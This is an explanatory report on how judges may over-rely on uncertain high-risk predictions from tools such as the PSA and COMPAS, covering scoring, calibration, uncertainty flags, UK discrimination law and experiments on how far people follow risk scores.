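# Judges' over-reliance on uncertain high-risk predictions under time pressure or without training

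## What a judge sees when a model predicts high risk

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely they are to commit another offence or miss a court date. Judges in many American courts see such an estimate when they decide on bail, and some see one when they pass sentence. Judges still make the decision, so it matters how they interpret the estimate. Over-reliance means giving a prediction more weight than its reliability warrants. Judges might be more likely to do this when they are short of time or haven't been trained to interpret uncertainty.

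In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a model predicts that an offender is at high risk of reoffending, and a yellow flag warns the judge that the prediction is uncertain. The judge agrees with the prediction and passes a strict sentence. The researchers write that the judge may be over-relying on the model despite the flag, particularly under time pressure or without training in interpreting uncertainty. The prediction may also be less reliable because the model's data included too few people from the offender's demographic group, which nobody in the courtroom can see. A judge who accepts the prediction uncritically then bases the sentence partly on that unreliable prediction.

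This case is hypothetical and comes from a paper on discrimination law in the United Kingdom, which included no experiment on judges. The case is deliberately simplified so that the model has only two categories and a high-risk prediction goes with a strict sentence. Real instruments have more steps between a person's record and the word "high", and each step hides some information from the judge.

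### From a record to a score

Most of these instruments are simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most deployed instruments use old statistical formulas rather than machine learning. The only advanced system they found in use was a decision aid that combines many decision trees, at Pennsylvania's Board of Probation and Parole. So complexity is rarely what keeps a judge from seeing how a prediction was made.

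The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the clearest example, because its whole formula is public. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, commissioned the PSA, which was built from about 750,000 American cases and completed in 2013. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide for decisions before trial, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which supports courts that use the PSA. The PSA adds up points for nine facts on file and produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

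Take a man of 22 whom the police arrest for stealing a car. Another charge against him is still pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction and one felony conviction, he has served a jail sentence, and he missed a court date last year. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) gives the points for new criminal activity, and his come to this:

| Recorded fact | Points |
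|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| No prior violent conviction | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |
| Total, out of a possible 13 | 10 |

A conversion table turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. Suppose the defendant scores a 6, the highest. In the developers' own data, 55% of people with a 6 went on to new criminal activity, compared with 48% of people with a 5 and 10% of people with a 1, according to Stanford Law School's (2019) factsheet on the instrument.

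Much of the information behind the score is no longer visible. The developers estimated how strongly each fact multiplies the odds of a new arrest, then rounded the results to make scoring easier. The man's total would drop by two points on his 23rd birthday, even if nothing else about him changed. A pending charge adds three points, more than any other item, though it may never end in a conviction. The developers tested hundreds of other facts, including employment, housing and drug use, and left out those that depend on an interview because they did not improve prediction. That finding describes 750,000 cases as a group, so a steady new job could still be relevant to this man. The data also covered only defendants whom a court had released at some point, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done outside. The outcome is an arrest, which is not the same as a crime (researchers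 call a systematic gap between the two "label bias").

Now suppose the man pleads guilty, and the sentencing judge receives a report from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool from Northpointe, now called Equivant. The company publishes little about how COMPAS works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a linear formula, which is another weighted sum.

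According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software ranks the sum against the scores of a norm group, a reference population of offenders, and reports the rank in tenths, or deciles. Deciles 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 means that the man scored above roughly 70% of the norm group. The decile alone gives no probability, so an 8 does not mean that he has an 80% chance of reoffending. The guide warns that if the norm group consists mainly of lower-risk people, individuals who do not have a high risk can receive high scores.

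The agency that uses COMPAS chooses the norm group. The guide lists eight, four for each sex, and Wisconsin's corrections department drafted a *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* to choose the best one for its own assessments. By default the software compares women with women, so a score of 8 means a woman ranks high among female offenders but doesn't show how she compares with men. In the main norm group, raw scores for general recidivism ran from −2.84 to 1.87, but the medium band that separates "low" from "high" covers only about −0.4 to 0.2, which is less than one standard deviation.

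The reader of the report sees a chart. A sample sheet, Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, has a bar for each scale, running from 1 to 10 under the words Low, Medium and High. The guide gives the crudest way to read it as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which it calls simplistic but a good place to start. A judge with many cases to hear and no training may well look only at the size of the bars.

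Finding the probability behind a risk label requires tracking how many people with that label are rearrested. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did this for a probation version of COMPAS and found that 16.9% of the low-risk group, 32.7% of the medium-risk group, and 53.8% of the high-risk group were rearrested. The rearrest rate rose with each category, but nearly half of the people labeled high risk had no new arrest.

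### Where "high" begins

Someone has to choose the threshold that turns a probability into a category. A person labelled high risk who does not reoffend is a false positive, and a person not labelled high risk who does reoffend is a false negative. The PSA figures show the trade-off between these errors. If a court called only a score of 6 high risk, about 45 of every 100 people with the label would be false positives. Lowering the threshold to 5 would catch more of the people who are going to be rearrested, but 52 of every 100 newly labelled people would not be rearrested. Data cannot settle how many people a court should wrongly label to catch one more, because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, that is a question of values.

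A PSA score does not come with a recommendation to release or detain. Local officials in each jurisdiction write their own matrix that matches scores to release conditions, so the same score can lead to different conditions in different places. The rate of new criminal activity among defendants with the same score can also vary. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, examined 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts in New Mexico and found that about 60% of defendants in the highest category had no new criminal activity, compared with 45% in the developers' data. So the man with the stolen car has about a 40% or a 55% chance of being rearrested, depending on which past defendants he is compared with.

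In the developers' sample, between 4% and 11% of people with the violence flag were arrested for a violent offence before trial, against 1% to 3% of the rest, according to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021). The flag marks a real difference in risk, yet at least 89 of every 100 flagged people were not arrested for violence. In Sargeant and colleagues' hypothetical, the model predicts whichever outcome is more probable, so "high risk" always means at least an even chance. With an estimate of 8%, the more probable outcome is no violent arrest, but the label still warns of one, and a warning designed for predictions close to 50% would never appear. The judge's trouble here would come from the label, whether or not the model was uncertain. APPR advises courts to report the likelihood of success instead of failure, which for the man with a 6 would change "highest risk category" to "45%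 likely to stay free of a new arrest".

### How good the estimates are

The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of nine instruments used in sentencing, in which the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. An instrument with an AUC of 0.70 puts three in every ten such pairs in the wrong order.

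Whether an AUC counts as good depends partly on who is rating it. APPR reports AUCs of 0.55 to 0.68 for the PSA and calls the bottom of that range "fair" and the top "good". The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports 0.65 to 0.74 for COMPAS and calls 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate". A judge who hears only these labels could think the less accurate tool is the better one.

AUC measures only how well an instrument ranks people, so an instrument could rank everyone correctly and still give each person twice their true probability of reoffending. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are accurate, so that about 30% of the people with an estimate of 30% reoffend. The New York study found that expected and actual rearrest rates were closely aligned, which is reassuring, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report a measure of calibration.

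An estimate can also be calibrated for everyone together but not for each group. Suppose that 1,000 people receive an estimate of 50%, and 500 of them reoffend. If 800 of them are men, of whom 440 reoffend, and 200 are women, of whom 60 do, then the true rate is 55% for the men and 30% for the women. Within-group calibration requires the estimate to match the outcome in each group separately, and here the estimate is far too high for women. These numbers are invented, but research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that treating female offenders like male ones can overstate the women's risk.

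A single estimate is also uncertain, for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. Whether the 22-year-old is arrested again depends on things that have not happened yet, such as whom he runs into, and more data about the past would not remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model, because its training data included few people like him or its designers left out something that matters. More or better data could reduce it. An estimate of 55% may rest on thousands of similar cases or on a handful, and a judge cannot tell which from the number alone. If it rests on a handful, the case file may contain information the model lacked, whereas with thousands there may be little more to find out. Severson and colleagues recommend giving New Mexico's decision-makers more information about prediction uncertainty, above all for violent crime, where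 the PSA performed worst.

### Agreeing with a score and relying on it

An observer would see only that the judge in the hypothetical agreed with the model. Several quite different thought processes could have led to that agreement.

Suppose a judge reads the file, decides on a strict sentence, and only then opens the COMPAS report and finds a high-risk score of 8. She agrees with the score but didn't rely on it. If she had been leaning towards probation and chose prison because of the 8, she relied on it. She over-relied on it if she moved as far as she would have for someone almost certain to reoffend, because about half of the people labelled high risk are never rearrested.

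*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance more narrowly, as accepting incorrect advice. That definition works in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer, but it fits a courtroom poorly because nobody knows at sentencing whether the prediction is correct. A prison term may prevent anyone from ever finding out, and one defendant who doesn't reoffend does not refute an estimate of 55%. This report therefore defines over-reliance by how much weight the estimate deserved when the judge used it.

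Automation bias and anchoring could each produce over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking other available information. A judge with this bias sees the 8 and skips the pages about the man's new job. Anchoring is the tendency for a number someone has already seen to pull their later judgment towards it. An anchored judge reads those pages and counts them in the man's favour, but her estimate still ends up closer to 8 than if she hadn't seen the score. More time might prevent automation bias, since she could read the rest of the file, but it is less clear that it would prevent anchoring.

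### Why a sentence is harder to interpret than a bail decision

APPR states that a judge deciding between release and detention at the bail stage may legally consider only two outcomes, court appearance and public safety. The PSA estimates both, so the score bears directly on the legal question, although the judge also weighs the facts of the case and both sides' arguments.

At sentencing, a judge considers risk alongside what punishment the offence deserves and what might deter other people from committing it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing provided that it was not the sole basis for the decision. Risk can conflict with the other considerations over a single fact. Being 22 adds two points to the man's PSA total, but a sentencing judge could reasonably treat his youth as a reason for leniency.

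Over-reliance on a high-risk prediction is hard to recognise in practice. A judge may give a strict sentence after a high-risk label only because the crime was grave, or a light one despite fully believing the score because they thought the offence minor. To find out whether the score affected the sentence, one has to know what the same judge would have done without it.

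## How much weight an uncertain prediction deserves

We can't say that a judge over-relied on a prediction without some idea of how much weight it deserved. Sargeant and colleagues partly address this by measuring how uncertain each prediction is and having the system treat the uncertain ones differently. Their measure is good at finding predictions that are close to a coin toss, but it misses confident predictions based on very little data. A judge's other evidence should change those predictions most.

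### When the warning appears

The model in their paper labels a person high risk if the estimated probability of reoffending, p, is above 0.5, so a person at 0.51 gets the same label as a person at 0.99. The researchers distinguish such cases with Shannon entropy, which for two possible outcomes is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy equals 1 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. It is about 0.98 at 0.58 and 0.47 at 0.90. The curve is nearly flat near 0.5, so by this measure a prediction of 0.58 is almost as uncertain as a coin toss.

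Someone then has to choose a threshold, τ (tau). Any prediction with an entropy of τ or more triggers an intervention. If τ is 0.9, every prediction between about 0.32 and 0.68 triggers one. Sargeant and colleagues say the right threshold depends on the use, and they do not propose one.

With real instruments, a threshold of 0.9 would produce many warnings. The highest PSA score, at 55% in the developers' data, has an entropy of 0.99. No other PSA score is above 50%, so every "high risk" label would come with a warning, and the warning would add no information to the label. Raising τ to 0.995 would remove the warning from the top score, but then only predictions between about 0.46 and 0.54 would get one. Sargeant and colleagues note that the effect of a warning depends partly on how often judges see it.

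The warning's usefulness to a judge also depends on what else is on the screen. If she sees only "high risk", the warning narrows the probability to between 50% and 68%. If she already sees "58%", the warning adds no information, because the system calculated the entropy from that number.

### Showing the prediction or withholding it

Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways to handle an uncertain prediction. Under selective friction, the judge sees the prediction with the yellow flag. Under selective abstention, the system withholds the prediction and the judge decides without it. In both cases, the judge sees confident predictions without a flag.

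Abstention prevents a judge from over-relying on an uncertain prediction because she never sees it, but it also discards useful information. With the threshold τ at 0.9, the system would withhold predictions of both 0.33 and 0.67, even though the second person is twice as likely to reoffend as the first. Abstention also makes sense only if judges decide better without the prediction in exactly these cases, and Sargeant and colleagues think that assumption is often unwarranted.

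The Wisconsin Supreme Court added friction to the use of risk scores in *Loomis*, when it required five written warnings with every COMPAS report. One concerns studies that raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. Because the warnings are the same on every report, they cannot help a judge tell an uncertain score from a reliable one, though a yellow flag on uncertain predictions could, at least in principle.

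The definition of friction assumes that the decision-maker has been trained in what the flag means and why uncertainty matters. The judge in the hypothetical may not have been. If she wasn't, her over-reliance is partly a sign that the court introduced the flag without the intended training.

A judge can agree or disagree with an uncertain prediction of either kind, which gives four combinations:

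| Uncertain prediction | Judge | Sentence | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees | Strict | Over-reliance on the model despite the warning |
| Low risk | Overrides | Strict | Information the model lacks, or stereotypes and personal bias |
| Low risk | Agrees | Light | Sound judgment about the context, or uncritical acceptance |
| High risk | Overrides | Light | Knowledge of the person's rehabilitation, family or offence, or the same biases |

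The researchers worry most about a judge who overrides a low-risk prediction to pass a strict sentence, because the defendant would have been better off if the judge had followed the model.

A single sentencing decision cannot show whether a judge over-relied on the model, but a long run of decisions might. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the appropriate level of reliance as how often a rational decision-maker would follow the AI when the AI and the human disagree. Suppose a judge's own view differs from the model's in 100 cases, and a rational decision-maker would side with the model in 60 of them. A judge who sides with it in 85 is over-relying, and one who sides with it in 40 is under-relying. This is difficult to measure in a courtroom because someone would have to record the judge's view before she saw the score.

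### What probability justifies a strict sentence

Decision theory's standard rule for acting on a probability is to choose the action with the lower expected loss. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, apply it to cancer diagnosis. They suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so the rule is to report cancer whenever its probability is above about 1%.

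For a judge who must choose between a strict and a light sentence, let C_FP be the cost of a strict sentence for someone who would not have reoffended. Let C_FN be the cost of a light sentence for someone who does reoffend. The expected cost of the strict sentence is (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of the light one is p × C_FN. The strict sentence is therefore warranted on risk grounds only if:

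p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongful severity and wrongful leniency are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a prediction of 0.58 justifies a strict sentence. If wrongful severity is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 0.67, and the same prediction no longer justifies one. The break-even point for a prediction of 0.58 is when wrongful severity is about 1.4 times as bad as wrongful leniency. For the highest PSA score, at 55%, it is about 1.2 times, so a judge could fully trust that score and still find that it doesn't support a strict sentence.

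The 0.5 cut-off in Sargeant and colleagues' model rests on the value judgment that wrongly labelling someone high risk is as bad as wrongly labelling them low risk. A judge who treats "high risk" as a sufficient reason for severity accepts that judgment, perhaps without realising it. This would be over-reliance even if the probability were exactly right.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the warnings also go to the wrong predictions. If the threshold for a strict sentence is 0.67, the close calls are the predictions near 0.67. But with τ at 0.9, a prediction of 0.72 gets no warning even though it is close to the threshold, while a prediction of 0.35 gets one even though it clearly points to a light sentence.

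The rule leaves out much of what matters at sentencing. It assumes that a strict sentence prevents the new offence. If strict sentences prevented only half of such offences, the threshold for equally bad errors would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. The rule also ignores the burden that prison places on a person who would have reoffended, on his family and on the public. Judges also choose from a range of sentences, so a small increase in risk might justify a few extra months but not the maximum.

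Above all, the rule leaves out what the person deserves. Someone who steals a sandwich does not deserve ten years in prison, even if he is 95% likely to steal another. So the rule can show only how far risk alone supports a strict sentence. That is enough to test whether a judge gave the prediction too much weight, but not whether the sentence was right.

### Why the amount of data matters

The expected-cost rule uses only the predicted probability, p. A probability of 0.6 leads to the same choice whether it comes from 10 past cases or 1,000, even though a prediction from 10 cases is much less certain.

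Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists have argued for years about how much weight an uncertain prediction deserves. Stephen Hart, David Cooke and Christine Michie claimed that the margin of error around one person's risk is so wide that the estimate is virtually meaningless. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, replies with a story about two sisters who bet on pennies from their late aunt's collection. Their brother draws a penny from a jar, and a ticket pays $1 if the penny came from the Denver mint. After 111 draws from one of the jars, one sister's best estimate is that 17% of its pennies are from Denver, so she considers 17 cents a fair price for a ticket. She knows that the true share might be somewhat higher or lower, but this gives her no reason to choose a different price.

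Hart and his colleagues used the example of a card game that the player wins unless the card drawn is a diamond. They put the margin of error for the player's 75% chance of winning a single game at 12% to 99%. Mossman objects that they got this interval by treating the player as someone who knows nothing about decks of cards and has drawn only one card. The player can't be confident of winning any particular game, but 75 cents is still the fair price for a bet that pays $1.

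Mossman's argument is stronger for a single choice made with no further information. He shares the objection to courts confining people on betting principles, but says it is a moral and legal objection that has nothing to do with margins of error.

Even for a single choice, p must be estimated carefully when the sample is small. The brother drew nine pennies from one jar, all from Denver, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the jar held no others. Mossman's sister in effect adds half a penny of each kind to the count, which gives 0.95 instead of 1. It is also unclear which jar a defendant belongs to, since he is a member of many groups with different rates of reoffending. *On Individual Risk* (2014) examines attempts to derive one person's risk from group frequencies and concludes that none is entirely satisfactory.

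A judge is rarely in the sisters' position, because she has a file to read and can often ask for more information. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) accept that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide. They say it becomes relevant when a person can refuse to decide, delay the decision or reduce the uncertainty.

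Suppose one model bases its prediction on 10 past defendants who resemble the current one, 6 of whom reoffended, and a second model uses 1,000 such defendants, 600 of whom reoffended. Both models put the probability of reoffending at 0.6. The judge then reads a report on the defendant's job and family that is as informative as 10 more cases in which only 2 people reoffended. Adding these cases lowers the first model's estimate to 8 out of 20, or 0.40, but the second model's only to 602 out of 1,010, or about 0.60. If treating someone who won't reoffend as high-risk is as bad as treating someone who will as low-risk, the report should change the sentence only when the prediction came from the first model.

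More generally, if the model's estimate p rests on n cases and the judge's other evidence is worth m cases with a rate of q, the combined estimate is:

(n × p + m × q) / (n + m)

The prediction's share of the weight is n / (n + m), which is 50% for the small model and 99% for the large one. This answer is precise, but it depends on m, the number of cases the judge's evidence is worth, and judges aren't given that number.

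Thin data is not in itself a reason for leniency. New evidence should move a prediction based on thin data further than one based on ample data, whether it raises or lowers the estimated risk. If the report had been as damning as 10 cases in which everyone reoffended, the small model's prediction would have risen from 0.60 to 0.80.

The sum also assumes that the judge's evidence and the model's cases concern the same rate, which is sometimes false. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people had steady jobs and 40% of them reoffended, while 80% of the other 500 did. The overall rate is still 60%. A judge who knows these figures and learns that the man has a steady job should put his risk at 40%, even though the 60% rate comes from 1,000 cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the more general point that what looks like pure chance may turn out to be predictable once someone records another fact.

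A judge without such figures has less basis for adjusting the estimate. She may feel that a job makes a great difference, or she may double-count a fact already in the score, such as the man's age. Mossman accepts that factors outside an instrument can matter, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to adjust the estimate, because statistical tools usually predict better than unaided judgment.

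### Confident predictions that get no warning

Entropy depends only on p, so it is the same for 6 cases in 10 as for 600 in 1,000. The effect is more serious when the model is confident. This table adds the favourable report, worth 10 cases with 2 reoffenders, to four predictions:

| Reoffenders in past cases | Estimate | Entropy | Warning if τ is 0.9 | Estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
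| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.40 |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.97 | Yes | 0.60 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | No | 0.55 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.47 | No | 0.89 |

The prediction based on 9 cases in 10 carries no warning, even though it falls from 0.90 to 0.55 once the judge takes the report into account. Adding half a case of each kind, as Mossman's sister would, lowers the initial estimate only to 0.86, well outside the warning range. The prediction based on 600 cases in 1,000 carries a warning, but the report hardly changes it. A judge who reads a file closely only when she sees a warning would therefore focus on the case where the report matters less.

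Designers who want a warning to reflect limited data need a different measure. Bhatt and colleagues describe methods that train several models on the same problem and measure how much they disagree. Suppose one model gives a defendant a probability of 0.3 and another gives him 0.9. The average is 0.6, with an entropy of 0.97, the same as if both models had given 0.6. But the entropies of the two separate predictions average 0.68. The difference, about 0.3, is called mutual information, and it would be zero if the models agreed. A large difference suggests that more data, or a closer look at the file, could change the prediction.

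*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) compared several measures of uncertainty on standard datasets, including one from COMPAS. It checked whether each measure stays much the same when designers make small changes to a model's settings, and whether it matches the variation in real outcomes. Two elaborate measures based on disagreement between models failed both tests. Rosenblatt and Witter prefer √(p(1 − p)), which, like entropy, depends only on the predicted probability p. It did well at measuring how unpredictable outcomes are, but it doesn't reflect how much data supports a prediction. It gives the same value whether a p of 0.9 comes from 9 cases in 10 or 900 in 1,000.

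A court could improve on a yellow flag simply by showing the percentage alongside the number of past cases it is based on. Someone would still have to decide which past defendants count as similar, and judges might still misread the numbers.

### The legal case for warnings over withholding

Sargeant and colleagues prefer friction to abstention mainly for legal reasons. Under the UK's Equality Act, a neutral rule can amount to indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An entropy threshold is neutral, but models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so predictions about women and people from racialised communities may exceed the threshold more often.

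The researchers think direct discrimination is unlikely. It requires treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and entropy depends on too many other things, such as data quality and how well the model fits, to be a close proxy for either.

Poor calibration within a group can also push a prediction's entropy over the threshold. Suppose women receive an estimate of 50% when their true rate is 30%. A system with a threshold of 0.9 would intervene because the estimate has an entropy of 1, whereas an accurate estimate would have an entropy of 0.88 and would not trigger an intervention. Sargeant and colleagues think a discrimination claim is stronger in such cases because the designers could have corrected the error.

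Abstention disadvantages members of an under-represented group by making them more likely to go through a different procedure, in which a human decides without the model. An authority could defend this as a way to reduce wrongful decisions, but it would have to show that humans make fewer errors without the model. It would also have to explain why it didn't choose something less discriminatory, such as recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for different groups or using friction. Friction is easier to defend as proportionate because it keeps everyone in the same procedure and keeps the prediction available.

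Rosenblatt and Witter's results offer little support for abstention on this point. When their models abstained from uncertain predictions, the error rate fell, but the imbalance in outcomes between groups did not. They tested the models without human decision-makers, so their results cannot show what judges would have done with the withheld cases.

The argument fits sentencing less well than Sargeant and colleagues suggest. They rely on section 29 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers public functions, and on section 149, which requires public authorities to have due regard to equality. But Schedule 3 exempts judicial functions from section 29, along with anything that others do on a judge's instructions, and another provision of the Act makes the same exemption from section 149. Sargeant and colleagues discuss neither exemption. A judge who uses a risk score in sentencing is exercising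 a judicial function, so a defendant could not challenge the sentence under either section.

The argument is more relevant to public bodies that use such tools for their own decisions. For example, West Yorkshire Police has a system that grades people's likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body would probably breach the duty if it bought a risk tool without asking the supplier about calibration within groups. That might apply to a ministry that buys a tool for the courts, since choosing software is hardly a judicial function.

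Data protection law gives organisations an incentive to overstate human review, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 attaches safeguards to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation can show a reviewer a prediction with a yellow flag for uncertainty and claim that her involvement was meaningful, even if she agrees with the model every time. To guard against this, Sargeant and colleagues recommend that the system log the prediction's entropy and any warning, and that the reviewer record why she agreed or disagreed.

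### How warnings could lead to biased overrides

Friction is easier to defend in court, but Sargeant and colleagues concede that it has not been proven to produce better decisions. Whether it does depends on the design of the warning, the calibration of the model and the people who use it. A warning is meant to make the judge think again, but she could instead take it as permission to ignore the model and follow her own inclination.

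The evidence on overrides gives some cause for concern. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Sargeant and colleagues cite the study as evidence about lenders, but it bears more directly on their sentencing example than on their credit one because it is about judges.

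These results do not rule out a benefit from warnings, because a careless override does less damage when the prediction is uncertain. At a probability of 0.58, a judge who follows the model will be wrong 42% of the time, and one who overrides it without extra information will be wrong 58% of the time. At 0.90, overriding it this way would raise the error rate from 10% to 90%. Warnings could therefore improve decisions if they led judges to shift their overrides from confident predictions to uncertain ones, even if the judges had no special insight. Decisions would probably get worse if warnings only added overrides.

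A yellow flag marking a prediction as uncertain might also change the personal consequences a judge faces for overriding it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She thinks the results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A yellow flag could work similarly, since a judge who departs from a prediction could point out that it was marked as uncertain. That would make it easier to be lenient after a high-risk prediction and, equally, to be severe after a low-risk one.

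Even judges who respond to every warning in the same way could produce unequal results. Suppose the model predicts low risk for 1,000 people from a well-represented group and 1,000 from an under-represented one, and warnings appear on 200 of the first group's predictions and 400 of the second's. If judges override a quarter of the flagged predictions in each group, 50 people from the well-represented group and 100 from the under-represented group will receive strict sentences despite a low-risk prediction. If prejudice leads the judges to override 40% of the flagged predictions for the under-represented group, 160 people from that group will receive strict sentences instead of 100.

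## Experiments in which people decide about defendants with a risk score

A judge might accept a high-risk label without testing it for at least four reasons. A score she has already seen may pull her own estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. Accepting the label also takes a second, while checking it against the file takes much longer. She may defer to the label because a number calculated from thousands of cases looks more objective than one person's impression. Finally, she is more likely to be blamed for releasing someone who commits another crime than for imprisoning someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because the victim and the newspapers can see only the first mistake.

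Experimenters have tested anchoring much more thoroughly than the rest. Their evidence on risk scores comes mainly from members of the public, who may behave differently from judges.

### How far lay people follow a score

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, gave 103 people in the United States short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description listed the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers had built the program to be about as accurate as COMPAS, and they told participants that the program was right 68% of the time.

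Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. This understates the program's influence, because participants already agreed with it in 3,692 cases. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, or 23%. The other 50 changes were away from the program's answer.

The researchers conclude that advice had a stronger effect when the program predicted no reoffending, since 260 of the 390 changes were in that direction. But the program made that prediction about twice as often, and participants had disagreed with it more. Their own counts point the other way if one looks only at disagreements:

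| Program's prediction | Disagreements before the advice | Disagreements after the advice | Net fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 309 | 229 | 26% |
| Will not reoffend | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |

Neither calculation shows which kind of advice is more persuasive, because the result may depend on which 50 defendants were used. The experiment also included only about four wrong high-risk predictions. The program was 68% accurate, so it made about 16 errors in 50 cases, and three-quarters of those errors were failures to identify people who reoffended.

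Participants went against the program's prediction more often in difficult cases, which the researchers identified by a COMPAS score near the middle of the scale. Nobody had told the participants which cases were difficult, so they probably inferred this from the descriptions. They also became more confident when the prediction matched their own view. A high-risk label could therefore make a judge who already favours prison more confident in that decision without changing it.

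Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a much larger influence. They recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested before trial, in steps of ten percentage points. One group saw only the facts of each case, while the other also saw a statistical model's estimate. More accurate answers earned more money. For each defendant, Green and Chen then calculated:

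influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. Suppose people estimate a defendant's risk at 40% on their own, and people who see a score of 60% estimate it at 52%. The influence is then 12/20, or 0.6. The average in the experiment was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

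Much of the difference between the two experiments' results probably comes from how the researchers measured the score's influence. Someone who raises her estimate of the chance of reoffending from 40% to 48% after seeing a score would still answer "no" if asked whether the defendant will reoffend, so Grgić-Hlača and colleagues would have recorded no change. Green and Chen's scale is closer to sentencing, where a slightly higher estimate of risk could add a few months. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also suggest that telling participants about the program's modest accuracy may have made them take it less seriously.

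An influence of 0.61 doesn't show over-reliance, because giving the score that much weight or more may have been justified. Green and Chen counted an estimate of at least 50% as a false positive if the defendant then stayed out of trouble. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it and 10.1% for the model alone. Of the 156 participants who described their strategy, the ten who said they simply followed the score did best, and the nine who said they ignored it did worst. On average, participants would have done better by relying on the model more.

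Participants were bad at judging when to rely on the model. It did better on some sets of 25 defendants than on others, but participants' ratings of its accuracy had no detectable relationship to how well it had done on their set. Participants who were more confident in their own predictions also tended to do worse. These findings are evidence against the idea that a judge will notice an unreliable score and discount it.

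The score's influence also depended on the defendant's race when the score was higher than people's unaided estimate. In those cases, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, compared with about 0.6 for both groups when the score was lower. Participants were also more willing to raise their estimates for defendants with more prior convictions, even though the score already reflected those convictions.

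### Seeing the advice before or after judging

If advice works as an anchor, people should judge better before they see wrong advice than after. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments with lay people, who judged whether defendants were guilty, not whether they would reoffend.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with seven witness statements each. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave a judgment with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave a judgment first and then saw the rating. These are the results for the case in which the AI was wrong:

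| | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgment with no rating on the screen | 37% | 66% |
| Correct answer when confirming or modifying the rating | 34% | 43% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 20% | 14% |

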